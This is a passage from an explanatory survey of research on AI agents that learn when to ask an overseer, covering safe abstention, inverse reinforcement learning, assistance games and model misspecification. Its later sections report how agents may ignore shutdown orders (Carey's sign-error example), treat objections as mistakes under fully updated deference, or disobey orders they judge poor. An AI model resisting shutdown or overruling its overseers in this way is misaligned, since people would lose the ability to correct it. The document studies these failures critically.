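Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region around the known situation, with a radius of log *T* for *T* steps, and divides it into small cells. The agent always abstains outside the region. Inside it, the agent commits in each cell until it learns from the results that committing there is harmful. For a million steps the radius is 13.8, so if *L* is 1, the agent loses at most about 14 points from a mistake.

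Two negative results show why the region must exist but be limited. If very distant situations are common enough, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is far away, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because an agent that abstains does not find out what would have happened, so it cannot learn anything without risking a disaster.

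When one number describes each situation, the main part of the regret limit grows as *T*<sup>2/3</sup> times the square of log *T*. For a million steps this is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstained would lose at most a million, so the guarantee is useful only over longer periods. As in the work with an overseer, it weakens quickly as *n* grows.

The model assumes that abstaining is safe. That holds for an assistant that leaves a table unbooked, but not for a self-driving car on a motorway, which cannot safely give up control. Liaw and Plaut also note that no mistake in their model is permanently irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any single loss.

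### When the answers need correcting

The agents so far either use answers as given or assume that the overseer acts safely. But an adviser who is wrong can still be useful if her errors are predictable. Suppose a weather service always forecasts temperatures three degrees too high. Its squared error is 9, and asking adds a penalty of 1, so the total loss is 10. If the agent's own forecast has a squared error of 4, asking seems pointless. Once the agent learns to subtract three degrees from the service's forecast, the total loss from asking falls to 1.

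The agent has to get some answers from an adviser before it can learn how to correct them. Until then, the adviser looks worse than she is, so the agent may stop asking too early and never find out. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (October 2026), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues designed an algorithm that allows for this. It estimates how good each adviser could be after correction and favours those whose potential is still uncertain. Its regret, measured against a reference that already knows the best adviser and correction for each case, grows roughly as the square root of *T*.

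Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on one synthetic data set and on weather data from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. The advisers were simulated sensors or trained models, not people. The method's cost, including fees for advice, was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the answers unchanged. When the researchers multiplied the fee by fifty on the Jena data, the share of cases in which the method asked for advice fell from 96% to 0.1%.

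Most of the gain seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from choosing better moments to ask. When the researchers gave two other methods the same ability to correct answers, the new algorithm beat both only on the Delhi data and tied with one of them on the other three datasets.

The method assumes that errors have a known limit and that asking for help doesn't change the outcome. It also has to learn from the true outcome after every forecast, whether or not it asked. These conditions suit weather forecasting but not the Heaven or Hell problem, where the agent sees the outcome of only one action and cannot go back to try the other.

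## What changes when the machine infers the person's goals instead of copying actions?

An agent that infers the overseer's goals needs to ask her only when the answer might lead to a better decision, whereas an imitator needs to ask whenever it cannot predict what she would do.

### From choices to goals

The simplest assumption would be that people always choose the best action for their goals. But then a single slip would rule out the person's true goal for good. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assumes instead that people choose better actions more often. If the overseer's reward function is *R*, the probability that she takes action *a* in situation *s* is

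P(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp[β*Q*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *a*)] / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp[β*Q*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *b*)]

Here *Q*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total reward she can expect if she takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. The function is exponential, so each extra point of *Q* multiplies an action's relative probability by the same factor, about 2.7 when β is 1.

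Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over reward functions, where *D* is the set of recorded choices:

P(*R* | *D*) ∝ P(*R*) × Π<sub>*i*</sub> P(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *R*)

For example, the lunch assistant might consider two hypotheses about the manager equally likely. If she wants guests back on time, the café is worth 2 points to her and the noodle bar 1. If she wants to save money, the café is worth 1 and the noodle bar 3. With β = 1, she would choose the café 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. If she books the café, the assistant's probability that she cares about time rises from 50% to 86%.

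The result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the same booking would raise the probability to only 54%, and with β = 10, the assistant would be almost certain. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) treat β as known and note that this is usual in the field.

The calculation is also slow, because the computer has to solve a planning problem to find *Q* for every reward function it considers. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needed about 12,000 sampled reward functions to approximate the posterior in a grid with only 100 squares. They reduced the work to about 70 planning problems by first searching for one good reward function and then sampling only near it. This shortcut can miss other reward functions that fit the data equally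 well but are far from the first one.

### Why many goals fit the same choices

Even with unlimited recordings, the machine may not be able to identify the overseer's goal. Adding five points to every restaurant's reward changes none of the manager's choices, and doubling all the rewards while halving β gives the same predictions. The machine also can't learn from the recordings what she thinks of restaurants she had no way to book.

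*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a person who shows a robot where to put a vase by placing it in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the middle, above a certain cup, or anywhere on the table. The same placement satisfies all three goals until someone moves the cup.

The overseer's mistakes can help. If the manager always picks the café, the assistant learns that she prefers it but not by how much. If she picks it 73% of the time and β is 1, she must value it about one point more than the alternative. Lopes and colleagues similarly point out that a demonstrator who sometimes chooses second-best actions reveals a ranking of the options.

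A change of surroundings helps too. If the nearest restaurant is also the cheapest, no number of bookings from the same office will show whether the manager cares about distance or price. Bookings from a month in another district might, if the nearest restaurant there isn't the cheapest. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that demonstrations in just two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

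### What an inferred goal is good for

An agent that knows the overseer's goal can do better than she does. In the example with β = 1, a manager who cares about time still books the noodle bar 27% of the time and earns 1.73 points on average. A clone would do the same, while an assistant that has inferred her goal would always book the café and earn 2 points. The assistant can also plan around its own abilities instead of copying a plan that only the manager could carry out.

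The other advantage is that a goal can carry over to new surroundings, as with the robot crossing a city. Villin and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds that shared one reward function but differed in where each action led. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations and then tested it in 1,000 new worlds. The training worlds differed from one another by about the same amount in one test and by uneven amounts in the other. The figures below are worst-case losses compared with the best possible policy, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

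| Method | Demonstrations from | Equal differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | One world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Goal inference | One world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust imitation | Varied worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Goal inference | Ten worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Goal inference | Worlds the agent chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Inferring goals from demonstrations in a single world did slightly worse than cloning, because the agent found a reward that explained those demonstrations but led to poor actions in other worlds. When the worlds differed about equally, variety in the demonstrations accounted for most of the improvement, and an imitator with varied demonstrations came close to the best result. When the worlds differed unevenly, the agent also had to choose well where to ask for demonstrations.

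These advantages depend on a correct model of how choices reflect goals. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) varied how rational a simulated robot assumed its teacher to be. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. If it assumed the teacher acted at random, it learned nothing from her. If it assumed she was nearly perfect, it predicted the same path for many different goals, so it could not tell from her path which goal she had.

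### When a question is worth its cost

A goal-inferring agent can put a price on a question. Without asking, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. If it asks first, it can choose the best action for each possible answer. The value of the question is the difference:

value of asking = E<sub>answer</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(reward of *a* | answer)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E(reward of *a*) − cost

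Suppose the assistant could order an expensive tasting menu in advance (action A). Under hypothesis H1, the manager wants to impress her guests, and ordering the menu is worth 10 points. Under H2, she is close to her spending limit, and ordering it loses 20. Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking a question loses 1.

If H2 has a probability of 30%, ordering without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, because the assistant then orders only if H1 is true. It should therefore ask.

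If *p* is the probability of H2, ordering is worth 10 − 30*p* and asking is worth 9 − 10*p*:

| Probability of H2 | Order at once | Ask first | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.4 | 8.8 | 0 | Order |
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 | Order or ask |
| 30% | 1 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
| 60% | −8 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | −18.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Do nothing |

The agent stops asking when the probability of H2 falls below 5%, because at 5% the expected loss from a 20-point mistake is one point, the same as the penalty for asking. It also stops above 90%, where it is sure enough of H2 to leave the menu alone. If the mistake lost 2,000 points, the agent would keep asking until the probability of H2 fell below 0.05%.

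Less reliable answers make the assistant stop asking sooner. If the manager misreads the question one time in ten, asking at 30% is worth 4.7 instead of 6, and the lower threshold rises from 5% to 10.5%. But an answer that the assistant can use for a hundred similar lunches is worth a hundred times as much, so asking would be worthwhile at much lower probabilities.

If no answer would change the decision, asking the question has negative value, however little the agent knows. If one restaurant is both the cheapest and the nearest, the assistant has no reason to ask whether the manager cares more about price or distance, and may never find out. The rule also relies on the agent's own estimate of *p*, which can be badly wrong if the true goal is missing from its hypotheses.

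### Choosing which question to ask

The calculation above compares asking one question with asking none. A robot learning a task could ask about any of thousands of situations, and several research groups have proposed ways to choose among them.

Lopes and colleagues' agent asks about the situation where it is least certain how the overseer would act. To find it, the agent draws reward functions from its posterior and works out the best policy for each. For every situation, it then measures how much these policies differ in the probability they give to each action. It asks about the situation where they differ most, adds the answer to its data, and repeats the process.

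In one demonstration, the agent had to find the highest point of a curve along a line of 21 positions. It had seen the correct moves only near the two ends. It asked about position 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak at 0.15. In a 15 × 15 grid with one hidden goal, it needed about a third as many answers as an agent that asked at random.

The advantage disappeared in a 10 × 10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward. The machine can infer little about the other squares from an answer about one, so no choice of questions can help much. The agents that tried to avoid catastrophe without a regular overseer failed for the same reason.

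Melo and Lopes (2013) explained the advantage theoretically in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method builds on binary search, which picks questions that split the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible. With perfect splits and reliable answers, ten questions are enough to find one reward function among a thousand. They proved that under suitable conditions, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of answers.

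Uncertainty about the overseer's action can still be a poor guide to what the agent should ask about. Bajgar and colleagues describe two situations. In the first, the agent knows the best action but not whether it is worth 5 points or 7. In the second, it does not know which action is best. Lopes and colleagues' measure is 1.0 for the first and 0.86 for the second, so the agent asks about the first, where it would already choose correctly.

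A related method from 2023 picks the starting points from which the agent expects the overseer's actions to be least predictable. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid containing a "jail", a square that nobody can leave and where every action has the same result. The method kept asking about the jail and learned nothing useful, because the overseer's choices there are random.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, applied the value of information directly. For each possible question, their program predicts the answers, updates its beliefs for each answer, plans again, and calculates how much reward it would gain. They compared this method with that of Lopes and colleagues in a 21 × 21 grid that could contain goals and puddles, with 2,500 possible reward functions.

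The value method always chose the better first question. When only near-term rewards mattered, it did better than the uncertainty method for all five questions, because it asked about places near the start. The uncertainty method did no better than random questions in that case. With a longer horizon, the uncertainty method did better on the fourth and fifth questions. The value method chooses each question as if it were the last, so its questions can each be good but work less well together than a planned sequence. Planning the whole sequence would take far too much computation.

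Even the single-question calculation is slow. In a driving simulation, the uncertainty method evaluated each question about 200 times faster, and it did better when both methods had less than about three seconds to choose. A combined method used the faster one to rank sixteen random questions and the slower one to choose among the best of them. It did at least as well as either alone at every time limit. A computer program acted as the overseer in both experiments, so the results don't account for the effort of reading and answering a difficult question.

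Brown and colleagues wanted their robot to avoid the worst mistakes. It makes a plan based on its best guess at the overseer's goal. For each situation, it calculates how much that plan would lose under every sampled reward function, then finds the level that 95% of those losses do not exceed. This level is called the value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance. The robot asks about the situation with the highest value at risk and stops asking when the value is below a chosen limit in every situation.

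In a simulated grid with a barrier, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero. The researchers also simulated a robot that learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot made smaller placement errors when it chose the most informative of 50 random table layouts each time than when it used layouts picked at random. On average, the error stayed within the robot's estimated limit, which became tighter with more demonstrations.

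However, a 95% limit ignores the size of the losses in the worst 5% of cases. In the tasting-menu example, the value at risk of ordering is 20 points when H2's probability is 6%, but zero when it is 4%. At 4%, it would still be zero if the mistake lost 2,000 points, although the expected loss would then be 80 points.

In Bajgar and colleagues' method, the agent asks for the demonstration that should reveal most about whether its planned actions are nearly optimal. It ignores details of the reward that would not change those actions. In a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting points, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited squares reached zero loss within 50 questions. The unweighted version did about as well as Brown and colleagues' method in this test, so the weighting seems to explain the improvement.

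They also proved a limit on the expected number of questions before the agent's loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

4*h*|*A*|²(|*A*| − 1)³|*S*| / [δ(1 − e<sup>−β(1−γ)ε</sup>)²]

|*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of situations and actions, *h* is a limit on the initial uncertainty, and γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward keeps of its value with each step of delay. For a hundred squares, four moves, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion questions. The proof shows that the agent will eventually finish but not that it will do so in a reasonable time. The authors call it the first guarantee for imperfect experts, although Melo and Lopes had already modelled an expert who sometimes chooses badly.

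Villin and colleagues' agent chooses the environment in which the overseer demonstrates, picking the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least. A laboratory might change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, which is often cheaper than another hour of a skilled operator's time. Given a hundred random mazes to choose from, the agent did as well with 20 demonstrations as an agent that took the mazes in turn did with 100.

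The machine often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The simulated overseer wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that she was indifferent between all the squares she could reach.

By the accompanying theorem, the agent's loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are available. The theorem applies to an agent that first tries each environment in turn, but the agent did better in most of the tests when it skipped this phase. The agent may still incur loss in a new environment, because more demonstrations in the available environments can't reveal a part of the overseer's goal that none of those environments reveals.

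### A game with a shared goal

In all these methods, the overseer either acts as if the machine were not there or answers whatever the machine asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this leaves out teaching. A person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

They therefore describe the task as a two-player game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and others call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot aims to satisfy the human's desires without acquiring them. If she wants coffee, it aims for her to have some.

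The designers need no separate rule for asking, because a question is one of the robot's possible actions. Asking is a good choice whenever the answer is expected to raise the shared reward by more than the interruption lowers it. The tasting-menu calculation is a very small game of this kind, in which the manager always answers truthfully.

The human also has a reason to teach, which can make her demonstrations differ from her ordinary behaviour. In the paper's example, she first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and only she knows θ.

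Say θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot would infer that she prefers staples, but not by how much, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1 point, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which is 4.1 more.

She should make one of each when the total of 51 points is higher than both 92(1 − θ) for staples and 92θ for paperclips. This is true when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

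In a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, the robot learned more from simulated teachers who considered what it would infer than from experts who just performed the task. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) objects that real people may find this kind of teaching harder, since they have to think about how the robot learns as well as the task.

The robot also has to know that the person is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's policy, including what she would have done with other goals. For example, choosing one paperclip and one staple shows that she values them exactly equally if she is ignoring the robot, but only that she values them roughly equally if she is teaching it. If the robot assumes the wrong policy, it draws the wrong conclusion even when her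 action is sensible.

Finding the best pair of policies is difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to remember only the state of the world and its current beliefs about the reward, not the whole history. The game then becomes a planning problem for a single imaginary coordinator, who tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each goal she might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the example of a robot that helps to cook without knowing the recipe. With ten recipes and four human actions, the coordinator has about a million rules to choose from at each step, and in reality nobody can program the human to follow the chosen one.

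For years, researchers studied these games with at most about twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in *Minecraft*, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A standard trial-and-error algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training almost every block it placed was wrong. Their program learns separately to predict the human's actions and the reward, then uses those predictions to plan.

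With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the target house and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. The best version of the standard algorithm built 7%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant built the walls one row too high, and after the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the row.

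The study is good evidence that a program can infer complicated goals while it works, but it doesn't test asking questions, because the assistant could only move, wait, and place or break blocks. The assistant also learned with a model of human behaviour, and the best such models combined imitation learning with planning. Even an assistant that infers goals may therefore need a model that imitates the person accurately.

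### Delegating to someone who knows the goal

Neither player in these games has a guarantee against irreversible mistakes. Kosoy's 2017 essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides such a guarantee for a special case. At any step, the agent can let the overseer choose the action. The agent doesn't know the world or the reward and never sees the reward, while the overseer knows both. In Kosoy's later delegative reinforcement learning, the agent sees its rewards.

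Let *t* be roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The value of the whole period lies between 0 and 1, so a single step is worth at most about 1/*t*. The agent in the proof works as follows:

1. It starts with *N* equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes the world, the reward and the overseer's behaviour.
2. It updates them by Bayes' rule and drops any whose probability falls below *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>.
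3. For each action, it calculates the expected loss, meaning how much long-term value the action would sacrifice on average under the remaining hypotheses.
4. If the smallest expected loss is below 1/(β*t*<sup>1/3</sup>), it takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

The overseer can make mistakes, but her probability of taking an action that loses value *L* must be at most e<sup>−β*L*</sup> times that of her most likely action. With *t* at a million and β at 100,000, the factor for wasting a single step is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.9, so she may waste a step almost as often as she uses it well. For a trap that would destroy half of all future value, the factor is e<sup>−50,000</sup>, so she must practically never enter it.

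The theorem requires β to grow faster than *t*<sup>2/3</sup> because otherwise two losses would not disappear over long periods. When the agent acts alone, it loses at most about 1/(β*t*<sup>1/3</sup>) at each of about *t* steps, or *t*<sup>2/3</sup>/β in total. It delegates on the order of *t*<sup>2/3</sup> times, and the overseer's imperfect choices lose about 1/β each time, which gives the same total. A stricter threshold would reduce the first loss but increase the second. In the example, each loss is about 10% of the total value, ignoring constants.

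With three actions and six hypotheses, the proof's limit on delegations is about 323*t*<sup>2/3</sup>. This exceeds the number of steps unless the agent plans at least 34 million steps ahead.

Like the later agent, this one can do better than its overseer, even though it never sees a reward. Suppose one action is a trap, one earns nothing and one earns a point, and the agent does not know which is which. The overseer avoids the trap but often takes the action that earns nothing. After watching her for a while, the agent identifies the action she takes most often and repeats it from then on.

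Kosoy also allows for a corrupted overseer. Someone might replace her, manipulate her or tamper with the channel that carries her answers, and her choices would then no longer be evidence of the true goal. The theorem assumes that the agent can avoid such events for a long time without giving up much value. It also assumes that, while the overseer is still reliable, she avoids corruption as strongly as if the agent would do as much harm as possible afterwards. The agent can then learn from her choices which actions to avoid.

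This keeps the agent from causing corruption but does not help it recover. Kosoy considers the assumption about the overseer much too strong, because an agent that has already learned a lot might notice the corruption and continue without the overseer.

The assumption that she knows the true world is also unrealistic. If she only has beliefs about it, and the agent's prior correctly reflects how reliable those beliefs are, the agent learns to do as well as anyone could with her beliefs. It may therefore walk into a trap she did not know about.

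### Imitation and goal inference compared

Even with the same hypotheses, the two approaches can differ in when they ask. Suppose the manager would certainly order the tasting menu under H1 and certainly not under H2. The pessimistic imitator, with its cut-off α at 1%, keeps asking until the probability of H2 falls below 1%, however serious a mistake would be. The goal-inferring agent stops asking at 5% if a mistake loses 20 points, continues down to 0.05% if it loses 2,000, and never asks if it loses half a point. It therefore asks less about trivial matters and more about serious ones, provided it estimates the loss correctly.

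| | Imitation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | What the overseer would do here | What she wants, and so which action is best for her |
| What a query reveals | Her choice in this situation, and in others that the hypotheses connect with it | Evidence about her goal, which can change decisions in quite different situations |
| When asking stops | When the leading hypotheses agree about her action | When no answer should improve the decision by more than the question costs |
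| What failure looks like | The agent does something she would not do, or copies a habit that does not suit the situation | The agent skilfully pursues the wrong goal and sees no reason to ask |

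## What happens when none of the machine's hypotheses about the person is right?

An agent that infers a person's goal stops asking questions once no answer seems likely to improve its decision. This can happen even when the person's true goal is not among the agent's hypotheses.

In the tasting-menu example, ordering gains 10 points if the manager wants to impress her guests (H1) and loses 20 if she is close to her spending limit (H2). Now suppose neither hypothesis is true. The guests are tax inspectors, and the manager mainly wants to avoid anything that could look like a bribe (H3). Ordering then loses 1,000 points. The designers never thought of bribery, so the assistant cannot represent H3.

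The assistant starts with a 30% probability for H2 and asks the manager whether she is close to her spending limit. She truthfully answers no. If one answer in ten is a misunderstanding, the probability of H2 falls to 4.5%. At that error rate, another question is not worth the penalty when the probability of H2 is below 10.5%, so the assistant orders the menu. It expects to gain 8.6 points but loses 1,000. If it had given H3 a probability of even 0.2%, the expected loss from H3 would have been 2 points, twice the penalty for a question, and it would have checked with her before ordering.

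The assistant would have avoided this mistake if it had asked whether to order the menu. But when the manager said no, it would have concluded that she was short of money. If the restaurant later offered the same menu for free, the assistant would wrongly accept.

More evidence does not help either, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. Suppose the manager does ten things that make sense mainly under H3, such as inviting an inspector's supervisor or filing a record of what everyone ate. H1 gives each of them a probability of 2% and H2 gives each 1%, so the ten observations together multiply the odds in favour of H1 by 1,024. The probability of H2 falls from 30% to 0.04%, and the assistant becomes almost certain of H1 even though H1 predicted her actions badly.

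### Why uncertainty does not secure lasting deference

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that an agent unsure of a person's goal has a reason to let her switch it off, since her order is evidence about what she wants. Designers would not need to write special code for obedience.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raised an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain agent can do better than obey by questioning and watching the person until it has learned everything she can teach it about her goal. Her orders then give it no new information, and if she still objects to its plan, it treats the objection as her mistake. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and the Berkeley group that works on assistance games, describes a hypothetical machine that plans to serve human preferences by filling the universe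 with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Its uncertainty about which colour that is gives it a reason to ask about colours but no reason to ask whether anyone wants the paperclips.

One action can suit several goals, as with the vase on the table. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that some uncertainty then remains even if the person never makes a mistake. But this uncertainty is only between goals already on the agent's list, so it doesn't protect against H3.

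If the agent has learned the right goal, ignoring a mistaken order may be what the person would want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this case with a simulated robot that receives an order at each step and can follow or ignore it. They proved that when the person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that infers her goal can get better results for her than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best.

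When its model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the same robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. For example, an assistant that considers only price can explain why a manager would pick the cheapest or the most expensive menu, but no weight on price makes the middle one the single best choice, so the assistant overrules her if she orders it.

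Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent can also ignore a shutdown order because of a programming error. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game with a shared goal.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1 point, and a risky one is equally likely to gain 2 points or lose 50, depending on the person's preferences. One agent in ten has a sign error and values the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if it learns her preferences perfectly. The error leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which subtracts 2.5 points from the average. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average however she plays.

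Adding an off switch makes no difference if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent expects to gain by carrying on. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action first and shut down any agent that disobeys. She then earns 0.9 points on average. This works only if the agent cannot avoid situations where the switch is available.

Carey considers two ways of removing an agent's motive to avoid shutdown. A large reward for shutting down makes agents that are working correctly shut down too. Compensating the agent for the reward it expected from continuing makes the outcome depend on incidental details, since the agent allows shutdown if avoiding it would bring a small loss and avoids it if doing so would bring a small gain. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest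 of the system is wrong. Unlike the reward schemes, this safeguard does not depend on what the agent believes about the person.

### Can designers keep the agent unsure?

One reply is to give the agent more hypotheses. Milli and colleagues found that a robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one, so they advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This works when the designers' list contains the feature that matters. Carey objects that for an advanced system the list would have to cover everything that could possibly matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Hadfield-Menell conceded a similar point in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, saying that truly advanced systems would need to track kinds of uncertainty that current inference methods cannot handle, and that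 assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis.

A long list of hypotheses may also shrink. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can modify themselves. Such an agent might discard a concept like consent because the concept doesn't improve its score. It would then treat a person's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility and doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

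Designers could instead reserve a fixed probability for "none of the above" that no evidence can reduce. Suppose they reserve 0.2% and assume that an unknown goal could make an action lose 1,000 points. The expected loss from acting is then 2 points, while asking loses only 1, so the assistant never stops asking about the tasting menu. It also never stops asking about noodles and pizza, because an unknown goal might make any action disastrous. If the designers reserve less than 0.1%, the rule by itself never prompts a question. The reserved probability is useful only with some independent guide to which actions are dangerous, for example that they are expensive or impossible to undo.

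Milli and colleagues describe a temporary version, in which the probability that the robot follows orders without question shrinks to zero over time. This makes the robot more obedient at first but does not ensure that it keeps deferring.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the institute's research plans, proposes a weaker requirement than having exactly the right prior. If *P* is the true distribution over possible rules and *Q* is the machine's prior, then for every rule *f*,

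*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*

This requirement is called a "grain of truth". With *k* = 1,000, the machine may underestimate a possibility by a factor of up to a thousand. MIRI reported early signs that a machine that meets the requirement could classify well and avoid catastrophes in some settings. The tasting-menu assistant fails it for every *k*, because it gives H3 a probability of zero.

### Goals and errors of judgement

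An agent could in principle consider every possible reward function, so that no goal is missing, but it would still have to decide which of the person's actions reflect her goal and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot do this from behaviour alone.

We can describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy: π = *p*(*R*). The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. Suppose a manager always books the noodle bar. She may like it best and choose well. She may like it least and reliably pick the worst option. Or she may have no preference and book it from habit. All three pairs of planner and reward predict the same bookings in every situation. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always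 a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. An agent that cannot narrow down the reward at all has no safe policy to fall back on, because for every policy there is some reward function that makes the loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and showed that preferring the simplest does not help here. The explanation "she wants whatever she does" adds only a few lines to a description of a person's behaviour. Reversing the signs of both the reward (what the person wants) and the planner (how she pursues it) adds almost nothing, so a person's goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple. A realistic planner has to include much more detail. In one experiment,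 for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that a realistic planner is longer than the absurd ones, though they argue for this without proving it.

Asking more questions does not remove the difficulty. The proof already assumes that the agent knows what the person would do in every situation, including how she would answer any question. A manager who reliably picked the worst restaurant might also report the opposite of her real tastes. The agent must start with some assumption about how people's choices relate to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions.

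The usual rule in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, is an assumption of this kind. It excludes the manager who always picks the worst. But it is only roughly true, so it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred goals become useless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly which errors in a model of behaviour leave the inferred reward good enough, given unlimited data. They count a reward as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

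Skalse and Abate (2023) report in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that the assumption that people always act optimally is very sensitive to error. The softer rule, with its exponential preference for better actions, tolerates at least moderate errors. A third standard model, based on maximising causal entropy, falls between the two in its tolerance of error.

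Milli and colleagues found a similar tolerance in a robot that acts on the single reward function that best explains the person's orders. It takes the same actions even if it misjudges how rational the person is, because the error only rescales the rewards. A robot that averages over its posterior can be misled, since the same error changes how much weight it gives the evidence relative to its prior.

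None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world. Suppose a free lunch is worth 3 points to the manager, but she gives up a lunch two steps away for 1 point today. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the delayed lunch was worth only 0.75 points to her. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.9 would infer that a free lunch is worth less than 1.24 points to her. It would then turn down a free lunch available today for something worth 2 points. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

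These results concern mistakes about how a goal produces behaviour. In all of them, the true reward is among those the algorithm can infer, so the results guarantee nothing about an agent that cannot represent bribery.

### Noticing what no hypothesis explains

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set the goal of "inductive ambiguity identification", which means recognising when the training data leave a case undecided and asking the user about it. They retell a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It had actually learned to measure brightness, because every Soviet tank in its training photographs stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and would ask the user about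 that case. The researcher Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to identify bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles in each day's slides.

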